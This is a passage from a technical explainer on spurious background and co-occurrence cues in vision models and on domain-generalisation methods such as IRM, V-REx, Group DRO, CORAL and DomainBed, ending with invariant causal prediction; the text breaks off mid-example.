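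Models trained on more data did not have smaller gaps on the artificial scenes. The average gap grew from 10.8 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million images, to 14.7 for OpenCLIP, trained on two billion. It also grew over three generations of DINO, from 19.3 to 23.9 points. The models also differed in which images they used and how they were trained, so the larger datasets may not have caused the increases. Among networks trained on the same data, larger ones had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap. OpenCLIP's gap fell from 16.5 points in its smallest version to 11.0 in its largest.

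The gap may persist because different collections share the same correlations, in which case adding a second collection would do little to reduce a network's reliance on them. Gairola and colleagues checked their typical and atypical pairs in Objects365, a separate collection of 1.7 million training images. A randomly chosen typical pair ranked above an atypical one at least 97% of the time. Of the pairs used in the scenes with never-seen combinations, 36% never occurred in Objects365 either.

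Large vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, also keep information about the background. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the model's vector for the whole scene, a long list of numbers representing the image, with the sum of its vectors for the object and the background. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for similar-sized networks trained on labels or images alone. The background's contribution therefore remains in the vector, where a classifier can use it.

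### Randomising the scene

If large collections do not supply enough variety, engineers can create it. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate simple objects on a table using only simulated images. For each image, the software randomly chose the textures, lights, camera position and distracting objects. The textures were deliberately unrealistic. The researchers wanted enough variety that the network would process real images as just one more variation. With real camera images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm.

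Random textures carry no information about an object's class, so relying on them doesn't help a detector during ordinary training. Randomising textures suits objects with a distinctive shape, such as the bare metal parts discussed earlier, but it would remove the colour that a ripeness detector needs. The network can also still learn to rely on any cue that the designer forgets to randomise, such as the table and the upright pose if every simulated object stands upright on a table.

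Gairola and colleagues applied the same idea to an object's neighbours. Ordinary copy-and-paste augmentation adds objects of random classes to a training photograph. Their sampling rule, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), favours unusual partners. If a is the class of the largest object in the photograph, the chance of pasting an object of class j is proportional to

exp( 3.5 × (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2 ).

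A class that never appears with class *a* is almost six times as likely to be chosen as a class that appears with *a* as often as chance predicts. In a final stage, AAS adds a few generated scenes to the training data. The table shows results for the small version of Co-DINO. A "gap" is the average precision with typical partners minus the average precision with atypical ones.

| Training | AP on COCO | Gap on COCO | Gap on artificial scenes |
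|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 51.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Mosaic (joins several photographs together) | 45.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Copy-and-paste | 52.1 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Copy-and-paste with AAS | 52.9 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Copy-and-paste with generated objects | 50.9 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Copy-and-paste with generated objects and AAS | 51.4 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

On the artificial scenes, ordinary copy-and-paste closed 38% of the gap and the version with generated objects closed 73%. AAS reduced the gap further in both cases. On real photographs, the gap barely changed. Mosaic had the smallest gap on COCO only because it lowered performance with both kinds of partner. The same generator made the generated training scenes and the test scenes, which might have favoured AAS, but its advantage remained on classes missing from those training scenes and on images from a second generator. The small effect on COCO suggests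 either that artificial variety does not carry over well to photographs or that unusual partners did not cause much of the original gap there.

Removing neighbouring objects worked less well than varying them. Gairola and colleagues erased one of the two object classes in suitable training photographs and trained the DINOv3 classifier on the results. Its gap on artificial scenes fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and its gap on COCO rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Erasing objects adds examples of the remaining objects alone, but none of them beside unusual neighbours.

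### Do random backgrounds remove the background?

Zaazou and Thomas used random backgrounds to remove background information from the vectors of CLIP and SigLIP 2. Their method has two steps. They first paste one object onto K random backgrounds and average the vectors that the original model gives these images. If each vector is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, the average is

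a ≈ v_object + (1/K) Σ v_background,k.

As K grows, the last term approaches the average of all backgrounds, which is the same for every object and so contains no information about the class. They then retrain the model to give each object the same target vector a on every new background, using the loss 1 − cos(f(x), a), where f(x) is the model's vector for the image x.

They also trained a control network on the same composite images using ordinary classification. They then kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its vectors, using versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in 95% or 100% of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

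| Network | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Random backgrounds, ordinary training | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| Random backgrounds, shared target vector | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

Random backgrounds helped greatly even with ordinary training, but the network trained this way did worse when the final classifier's data contained no counterexamples. This is probably because ordinary training on random backgrounds doesn't reward the network for using the background, but also does little to remove it from the vectors. If the vectors still encode the background, a later classifier trained on biased data can use it again. An engineer who fine-tunes a broadly trained detector on images from a single site faces the same risk.

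The birds and backgrounds for this training came from the same collections as those in Waterbirds, which makes Waterbirds an easier test. Zaazou and Thomas also tested the method on real photographs. In one task, all the cars in the training photographs were on grass and all the trucks were on water. The method raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points over the original CLIP, although its composites had included no trucks.

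Accuracy on real images depended on the choice of target vector. When Zaazou and Thomas gave all waterbirds one random target and all landbirds another, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on the artificial test but could fall as low as 11.7% on real photographs. The network had learned to ignore the background but had lost much of its learned information about objects. Even the successful version loses some ability to recognise backgrounds, which a detector may need for small or hidden objects.

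### How many environments are enough?

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) give a mathematical answer in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* They assume that training and future environments are independent random draws from the same distribution, and that at least one available model works acceptably in every environment. A model fails in an environment if its error there exceeds a chosen limit τ, such as 30%.

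A fixed model that fails in 10% of environments has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of passing in 30 randomly chosen ones, so 30 passes are fairly good evidence that a fixed model's failure rate is below 10%. But training chooses among a vast number of models, and some may pass in all 30 by luck. The number of environments needed therefore depends on how freely the models' passes and failures can vary across environments.

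The domain shattering dimension measures how freely the available models can succeed in some environments while failing in others. A set of environments is "shattered" if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some available model has an error below τ − α in every environment in the first group and above τ in every environment in the second. Here τ is the error threshold, and the margin α separates clear passes from failures. The dimension d is the size of the largest shattered set.

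A forest camera and a desert camera form a shattered pair if the available models include one that passes at both sites, one that passes only in the forest, one that passes only in the desert and one that fails at both. Passing in the forest is then weak evidence of passing in the desert. The pair is not shattered if every model that passes in the forest also does acceptably in the desert. When all environments are sufficiently alike, no pair is shattered, so d is at most 1.

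With n training environments, the share of new environments in which the chosen model fails is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

( d (log n)² + log(1/δ) ) / n.

Going from 10 environments to 1,000 reduces the first term by a factor of about 11, because n grows 100-fold while (log n)² grows ninefold. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, although for some families they have to add a few artificial environments.

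An engineer cannot use the formula to work out how many cameras to buy, because it leaves the constant unspecified and d is hard to calculate. Dwork and colleagues show that d is at most a constant times V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of models is. Large neural networks are very flexible, so this limit may be far above the number of environments they need in practice.

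The guarantee also applies only to a model that minimises the error in its worst training environment, not to one trained in the ordinary way. Suppose one model has an error of 30% in every environment, while another has an error of 0% in half of them and 50% in the rest. Ordinary training would select the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

The assumption of random sampling may not hold for real cameras, because researchers choose sites for access and for the animals they want to study. Even a random sample of sites in one country would give no guarantee for another. The result also covers a model's errors rather than the cues it uses, so a model that relies on grass to detect cows can satisfy the guarantee if cows stand on grass in every environment in the distribution.

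### More environments or more images from each?

Dwork and colleagues count environments and assume enough images from each to estimate a model's error there. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how many images that takes. The environments in this analysis all differ and need not come from a common distribution, but the images within each one are independent draws. For E environments with an average of N images each, Zheng derives the requirement

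N ≥ χ / (2ε²E) + κV / (εm).

Here ε is the acceptable excess error on the training images compared with the best possible classifier for each environment. V is again the VC dimension, m describes how clearly the classes separate, and χ and κ are further constants. The first term shrinks as environments are added, but the second does not, so even with unlimited environments, each one needs a minimum number of images.

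Zheng illustrates the trade-off with arbitrary constants. The second column below gives the resulting values for ε = 0.1. These values come from a simplified formula that drops a positive term, so they understate what the underlying bound requires. The third column gives the exact solution of that bound.

| Environments | Images per environment, formula | Images per environment, exact solution |
|---|---|---|
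| 1 | 971 | 1,941 |
| 10 | 142 | 275 |
| 100 | 59 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 50 |

The proof has a more serious problem. Its last step relies on one model shared by all environments having no more training error than a separate best model for each. In fact, the shared model has at least as much error, because each separate model is the best one for its own environment. The step holds only if a single model is best in every training environment. That would rule out the cases that matter here, where the background is useful in some environments and misleading in others.

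For new environments, Zheng adds a term that measures how much they differ from the training environments. Collecting more images from the training environments cannot reduce this term, and calculating it requires knowledge of the new ones. Zheng reports no experiments.

Two of the experiments above suggest that a team with a limited labelling budget should usually add new settings before more images from the settings it already has, though neither experiment tests the formulas. Fergus found that a tenth of the British images was nearly as useful as all of them once the classifier had broad training. Zaazou and Thomas came within 3% of their full result with only 50 cut-out objects instead of about 5,000, provided that each object appeared on at least 16 backgrounds.

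## Can training select what stays stable across environments?

Ordinary training pools the images from all environments and discards the record of where each image came from. That record can help identify unreliable cues, such as a background that predicts the class 95% of the time at one camera site and 60% at another. Several training objectives keep the environment labels and use such differences to determine which cues a network should rely on. Nearly all the experiments with these objectives use classifiers.

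### A task where colour misleads

Arjovsky and colleagues built the standard test, Coloured MNIST, from a collection of handwritten digits:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another.
2. Switch the label of a random 25% of the images. Shape now indicates the correct label 75% of the time, in every environment.
3. Colour each digit red or green according to its final label, but use the wrong colour for some of them: 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

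Ordinary training favours colour over shape here, as it does in the abstract version of the task that Kamath and colleagues analysed. Colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training images, so its log-odds weight is 1.73, compared with 1.10 for shape. Shape's only advantage is that its accuracy stays the same in the test.

### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which divides a network into a part, Φ, that turns an image into features and a classifier, w, that turns those features into an answer. The aim is to learn features for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment.

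Features that contain only colour fail this condition. After seeing a red digit, the best classifier gives the "red" label a probability of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. With features that contain only shape, the best probability is 0.75 in both environments.

Let R_e(f) be the average loss of a model f in environment e. The full problem is to minimise

Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being a best classifier on Φ in every environment e,

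where w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. This is a two-level problem, because checking any set of features requires finding the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it in three steps:

1. Replace the strict condition with a penalty for classifiers that are not the best in some environment. The distance between w and each environment's best classifier seems a natural choice, but it behaves badly. As the features carry less and less of the misleading cue, the best classifier multiplies what remains by a larger and larger weight, so the penalty jumps just where it should reach zero.
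2. Use the gradient instead, which measures how quickly an environment's loss would change if w changed. At the best classifier, the gradient is zero.
3. Fix w at the number 1, so that it simply multiplies the network's output. This is possible because Φ can absorb any other scaling.

The resulting objective, IRMv1, is

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient shows whether making all of the network's answers more confident, or less confident, would lower the loss in that environment.

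A network that uses only colour fits the pooled images best when it gives its answer a probability of 0.85. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient is the network's score (1.73) times the difference between its stated probability and its true accuracy, which is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the first environment and +0.087 in the second. More confidence would therefore lower the loss in the first environment and raise it in the second. These gradients cancel in the pooled loss, but their squares add up to 0.015. A network that uses only shape, with a probability of 0.75, has a gradient of zero in both environments. Its ordinary loss is higher, so it has the lower total only if λ is above about 19.

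The table gives the original results, as percentage accuracy.

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75 | 75 |

IRM's accuracy came within about six points of that of a network given no colour information. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that the comparison with ERM favoured IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, while ERM's settings were arbitrary.

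### Other quantities to hold constant

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, hold the loss itself constant. Their simpler method, V-REx, minimises

mean of R_e + β × variance of R_e,

where both are taken over the training environments. Using error rates as the loss, a colour rule has errors of 0.10 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. A shape rule has an error of 0.25 in both environments, so its variance is zero. The shape rule has the lower total once β exceeds 40. Equal errors alone would not be enough, because random guessing is wrong half the time everywhere.

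The other version, MM-REx, shows why the method is called "extrapolation". With two environments and one choice of its settings, it minimises twice the larger error minus the smaller one. For colour, this is 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30, which is the error in an imagined environment where colour is wrong 30% of the time. Shape still has an error of 0.25 there, so MM-REx selects shape.

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group:

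max over groups g of R_g.

Group DRO comes from earlier work, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it work for large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The cue it selects depends on the choice of groups. If each training environment is a group, the worst error is 0.20 for colour and 0.25 for shape, so Group DRO selects colour. If the groups are the four combinations of colour and label, the colour rule is always wrong in two of them, while the shape rule is wrong a quarter of the time in each, so Group DRO selects shape. This second grouping requires someone to identify the misleading cue in advance and label it in every training image.

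Feature alignment makes the features themselves look alike across environments, without regard to how they relate to the label. *Deep CORAL* (2016) penalises

‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

where d is the number of features and C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices in two environments. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together, and the penalty adds up the squared differences between all the entries. CORAL was designed to align labelled training images with unlabelled images from the place of use, but it can also align training environments with one another. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that two sets of features can have the same covariances and still differ in other ways.

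The table compares the objectives on Coloured MNIST. For Group DRO, each environment is one group.

| Objective | Quantity compared | Colour rule (two training environments) | Shape rule (two training environments) | Selected cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average error | 15% | 25% | Colour |
| Group DRO | Worst error | 20% | 25% | Colour |
| V-REx | Error in each environment | 10%, 20% | 25%, 25% | Shape, if β is large |
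| IRM | Best probability given the feature | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.75, 0.75 | Shape, if λ is large |
| CORAL | Distribution of the feature | Half red in both | About half low digits in both | Colour |

CORAL fails here because red and green are equally common in both environments, so a network that keeps only colour incurs no penalty even though the link between colour and label changes. Alignment can also remove useful features. If deer are common at one camera site and rare at another, a feature that identifies deer should have a different distribution at each, and alignment penalises that difference.

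### When the worst group has no errors left

Group DRO has a further problem with large networks, which can memorise every training image. The training loss is then near zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented memorisation by combining group DRO with either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping.

They tested this on Waterbirds, which they created, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men are rare in the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

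| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Preventing memorisation made ERM worse on the rare groups, because a network that can't fit every image fails first on them. With Group DRO, the same restriction more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA. When both methods were restricted this way, Group DRO's average accuracy was at most about 3 points lower than ERM's. On a third task, which used text, early stopping also helped Group DRO, but a stronger weight penalty did not. Group DRO still needs examples of the rare groups, and it failed on Waterbirds when Roder and Schweighofer removed them.

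### Backgrounds that pass the test

Varying the environments rules out misleading cues only if no combination of them stays stable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives how many environments this takes. In its model, each image has invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d_e environmental features, whose class averages differ between environments. If the image is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error, so IRM selects it.

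For example, suppose an image's background has a greenness and a roughness, with the same random spread in every class and environment. One class averages 2 for greenness and 1 for roughness in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. The other class's averages have the opposite signs. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for the first class and −3 for the other in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both. A third environment where the first class averages 1 and 1 would rule out the sum and every other combination of the two features. Without it, a network that relies on the sum looks invariant, but it picks the wrong class in a new environment where the first class averages −2 and −1.

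Real backgrounds vary in far more than two ways, and most datasets have only a few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a result for linear models, but it requires a number of environments that can grow with the number of inputs. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were enough in their experiments. But Coloured MNIST has only one environmental feature, which makes it an unusually easy case.

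For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well only where the training data lie:

1. Draw a ball around each training environment's average environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of its images.
2. For images inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. For all other images, use every feature, as ERM would.

On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the ideal one. As the number of environmental features grows, the share of training images outside the balls shrinks exponentially, and so does the IRM penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all the images fall outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the background's link to the label reverses there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. For example, a camera-trap classifier of this kind would ignore the background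 at its ten training sites but rely on it at a new site that differed enough from them.

The construction proves that a low penalty does not guarantee invariance outside the training environments, but it does not prove that training would find such a contrived network. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their results to V-REx and similar objectives, so choosing a different penalty of this kind does not remove the problem.

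### The gap between the penalty and invariance

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail because of how it simplifies IRM. It only checks whether scaling all the network's outputs up or down would help, and errors on different kinds of image can cancel out in that check.

Shape is the better cue by design: it is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the network's score and the label. The table covers images whose shape indicates +1 and shows the predictor that a very strong penalty selects. The average labels follow from the error rates.

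| Image | Predictor's score | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with shape | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Colour conflicts with shape | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

A truly invariant predictor would give 0.8 in both rows. This predictor is too confident when the cues agree and not confident enough when they conflict. Scaling its scores down would lower the loss on the first kind of image and raise it by the same amount on the second, so the gradient is zero in both environments.

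When colour is wrong 90% of the time, this predictor's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. The penalty therefore increased the reliance on colour. Adding more environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time does not help, because the solution stays the same.

All three predictors follow shape in every conflict, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. That difference still matters for a detector with a score threshold.

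The damage was smaller in real networks. On images built to match this example, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally well in the test environment. On the original Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 still did clearly better than ERM across a range of random settings.

Exact invariance is also fragile when data are limited. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the shape rule and changed the error rates by at most 0.005, a difference that random sampling could produce. Under the strict invariance condition, the only solution they then found was to output zero for every image. A moderate penalty tolerates such noise, but there is no established way to decide how strong it should be.

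### When equal errors are the wrong goal

V-REx assumes that a good predictor makes the same number of errors in every environment. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is false when some environments are harder than others, and that V-REx may then make a network perform equally badly in all of them.

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, tested this with a version of Coloured MNIST in which some digits had less reliable labels and were more common in one environment than in the other, so a rule based on the digit had unequal errors across environments. The V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for the digit rule and 0.0004 for the colour rule, so it favoured colour. With V-REx, accuracy in the test environment was 58.2%, compared with 67.4% when the environments had the same mix of digits. Their method, which weights the images to make the mixes comparable before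 comparing losses, scored 74.7% and 75.1% in the same two cases.

This weakness matters for detection because one road camera may record mostly distant cars and another mostly near ones. Even a detector that completely ignored the background would make more errors on the first camera's images, so a penalty for unequal errors would push training away from such a detector.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

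By 2020, researchers had published many methods for handling unfamiliar environments, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, which trains a network on all but one environment, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment. The paper compared nine methods on seven datasets, using 45,900 trained networks.

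Every method has settings, such as λ, and somebody has to choose them without seeing the hidden environment. DomainBed tries three ways of choosing:

- Use held-out images from the training environments.
- Leave out one training environment at a time and use the accuracy on it.
- Use images from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, because it requires the data that the method is supposed to do without.

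In Coloured MNIST, choosing settings in the first way undoes the effect of IRM, because colour also predicts the label in the held-out training images. On those images, a colour rule scores 85% and a shape rule 75%, so the selection favours settings that let the network use colour. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with settings chosen in the first way except in the last column.

| Method | Camera traps | PACS | DomainNet | Average, seven datasets | Coloured MNIST | Coloured MNIST, chosen on hidden environment |
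|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.2 | 85.7 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 47.9 | 84.4 | 35.7 | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 47.0 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 46.4 | 86.0 | 41.8 | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

The camera-trap images come from the sites that Beery and colleagues studied. PACS and DomainNet contain photographs, drawings and other styles of picture. The Coloured MNIST scores average over all three choices of hidden environment, so they are not comparable with the original 66.9%.

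No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. When the settings were chosen on the hidden environment, IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%, but IRM's lead came entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

ERM also beat the earlier published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation. Augmentation can remove some of the cues that vary between environments.

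ERM probably also does well on ordinary photographs because people label them by looking at the object. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that the link between image and label is then often stable and that ERM has a good chance of learning it. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, a quarter of the labels are switched at random, so colour always adds information that shape can't supply. In the log-odds calculation, an object cue that is right 99.9% of the time has a weight of 6.9, more than twice that of a background that is right 95% of the time. This argument is weaker for small, blurred or hidden objects, where the object alone may not determine the label.

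### Do newer methods beat ordinary training?

The DomainBed result has held up well for the older methods. In 2024, Wong and colleagues compared them on five of DomainBed's photographic and artistic datasets, keeping the image features fixed and using the hidden environment to choose the settings. ERM averaged 62.0%, V-REx 61.0%, IRM 60.1% and their own method 62.5%, performances they describe as "all similar". All the methods started from features that ERM had learned, so they had less opportunity to change which cues the network extracts.

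*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the effectiveness of pooled training a persistent puzzle and quotes a 2025 study in which a better-tuned version of ERM outperformed all the recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) starts from the strength of ERM and runs a similar check on models that combine several kinds of data. Some apparent confirmations are not independent. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, lists PACS scores of 85.5% for ERM, 83.5% for IRM and 86.2% for CORAL, but takes them from earlier publications.

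*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that a method can beat ERM. The table shows part of the paper's comparison, in per cent, with settings chosen on held-out training images. The average covers four DomainBed datasets. DeiT-S is a transformer, and MESSI is the paper's own method.

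| Method | Network | PACS | Camera traps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 47.2 | 59.8 |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 47.4 | 60.8 |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 48.8 | 61.9 |
| LFME | ResNet-50 | 84.9 | 49.5 | 60.4 |
| ERM | DeiT-S | 86.2 | 42.0 | 61.9 |
| GMoE | DeiT-S | 87.3 | 48.2 | 64.2 |
| MESSI | DeiT-S | 90.9 | 49.3 | 66.2 |

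CORAL did worse than ERM. Fishr, which makes the gradients similar across environments, gained one point. SAGM gained two points by looking instead for solutions that small changes to the network's weights barely affect. Switching ERM from ResNet-50 to the transformer raised the average as much as SAGM, but lowered accuracy on camera traps by five points.

Small gains like these depend on how well the baseline is tuned. ERM with ResNet-50 scored 85.7% on PACS in the original DomainBed study, which is higher than Fishr's score here. MESSI's lead of 4.3 points over ERM with the same transformer is harder to attribute to tuning, but part of it comes from a change in the network's design.

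### Does invariance everywhere discard too much?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that older methods fail partly because they are too strict, requiring a feature to behave the same way at all sites. At night, for example, the red of a fox's coat is a reliable cue at camera sites with a white flash but is invisible at infrared sites. Under this requirement, the network has to ignore colour even where it works.

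They express this as a trade-off between two quantities, each measured as information. The goal is to maximize the information a network's features keep about the label, minus a penalty for each pair of environments that can still be distinguished by their features within a class. Ten environments form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. For a fixed set of images, adding pairs can't reduce the penalty, so the best achievable total can't increase. If the features must match exactly, the information they keep about the label can't increase either.

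However, the mathematics does not show that discarding a feature lowers accuracy in a new environment. That happens only if the feature would also have worked there. On Coloured MNIST, ignoring colour lowers training accuracy by ten percentage points but raises test accuracy by 65.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on rotated and coloured digits by increasing the number of training environments while keeping the total number of images fixed. Accuracy rose and then fell, from a peak of 72.0% to 69.4% with the weakest CORAL penalty and from a peak of 67.7% to 59.8% with a penalty 500 times as strong. The larger fall under stronger alignment supports their explanation, although some of the fall may reflect having fewer images from each environment.

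Their alternative is to require invariance only within subsets of environments, which the network discovers during training. MESSI works as follows:

1. A shared network turns the image into features.
2. A small "router" decides how much weight to give to each of six further networks, called experts.
3. Each expert produces its own features, and the classifier uses their weighted sum.
4. For each class, a penalty aligns an expert's features between two environments, mainly when the router often sends images of that class from both environments to that expert.
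5. Further penalties encourage the router to choose clearly for each image and to use all the experts, and encourage the experts to learn different features.

In the camera example, one expert could use coat colour at the white-flash sites while another learned to do without it.

Experiments on PACS compared different ways of training the same set of experts. Ordinary training with the experts scored 89.1%, compared with 86.2% for the transformer without them. Aligning all the environments lowered the score to 87.1%, and aligning randomly chosen pairs lowered it to 87.0%. Aligning only the pairs that the router selected gave 89.0%, about the same as ordinary training. Adding the penalties on the router raised the score to 90.9%.

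These results support the claim that aligning everything can do harm. They are weaker evidence that subset alignment itself improves accuracy, since more than half of MESSI's lead over the plain transformer on PACS came from the experts alone. The router may also choose unsuitable experts in a new environment, where the images are unlike any in its training.

The full method takes about 12 times as long to train as a ResNet-50 with ordinary training (ERM). A cheaper version takes about four times as long and averages 64.3%, almost the same as GMoE, an earlier method that also uses experts. On the camera-trap dataset, which is the most similar to using a detector in new places, the full method scored 49.3%, only two points above ERM with ResNet-50.

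## Is a stable feature a causal one?

Invariant risk minimisation and similar objectives select for features whose link to the class stays the same in every environment. The idea comes from research on causation, where a cause keeps producing its effect when other things change. A detector's designer has to reason in the opposite direction, inferring that a feature will stay reliable in use because it was stable in the training data. That inference needs assumptions that cannot be derived from the training data.

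### Causes keep their effects

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For a river, the arrows could run from rainfall to the water level and from the water level to the reading on a gauge. Each arrow stands for a mechanism:

level = rainfall + other inflow

reading = level + gauge error

An intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. Bending the gauge's needle changes the reading but not the river.

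Suppose other inflow and gauge error each have a variance of 1 all year, while rainfall has a variance of 1 in the dry season and 4 in the wet season. The table shows the best linear rule for predicting the level, with every quantity measured from its average.

| Features used | Dry season | Wet season | Same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 × rainfall | 1 × rainfall | Yes |
| Reading | 0.67 × reading | 0.83 × reading | No |
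| Both | 0.5 × rainfall + 0.5 × reading | 0.5 × rainfall + 0.5 × reading | Yes |

The rule that uses the cause is stable, and the rule that uses only the effect is not. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this difference into a method for finding causes:

1. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, fit a rule that predicts the target.
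2. Reject the set if the rule or the spread of its errors differs between environments by more than chance would explain.
3. Report only the features that belong to every remaining set.

In the river example, two sets of features remain, rainfall alone and rainfall with the gauge reading. Both are equally stable, although the gauge reading does not make the river rise. A stable rule can therefore include features that are not causes, so the method keeps only the features that all the remaining sets share. Here it correctly reports rainfall, the only feature in both sets.

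If each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a stable set, the method has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false causes. This is because the true causes form a stable set, and as long as the test keeps that set, the overlap of the kept sets can't contain anything outside it. The guarantee requires that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes. It also requires that the environments don't change how the target arises, a condition that *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) calls structural invariance.

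Because the method is this cautious, it often identifies no causes. With a single environment, nothing varies, so even the empty set passes and the overlap is empty. The overlap is also empty when two stable sets have no feature in common. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) notes that the method's ability to find real causes depends heavily on which environments it has. For linear models, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on each variable other than the target is enough to find all the causes. Sometimes a single intervention on the right cause is enough. Changing an effect of the target only rules out that effect, and changing an unconnected variable provides no information.

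The method also needs a list of named variables, and each added variable doubles the number of sets to test. A photograph has only pixels, so invariant risk minimisation tries to learn suitable features instead.

### From "stable" to "causal"

The argument from stability to causation has four premises:

1. The feature predicts the class by the same rule in every observed environment.
2. The environments differed in ways that would have broken the link if the feature were not a cause.
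3. No hidden variable affects both the feature and the class.
4. The way the class arises was the same in every environment.

If all four hold, the feature is a cause. To conclude that it will also be reliable in a new place, the designer must assume that the class arises the same way there.

Data can support the first premise, although a test may miss a real difference when there are few images. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which concerns environments that nobody observed. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) give one version of what this premise would require: the training environments together must cover every combination of causal and background factors. They point out that nobody can verify this with only a few environments.

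When the third premise is false, a real cause can look unstable. Suppose that storms bring rain and also push seawater up the river, and that nobody records the storms:

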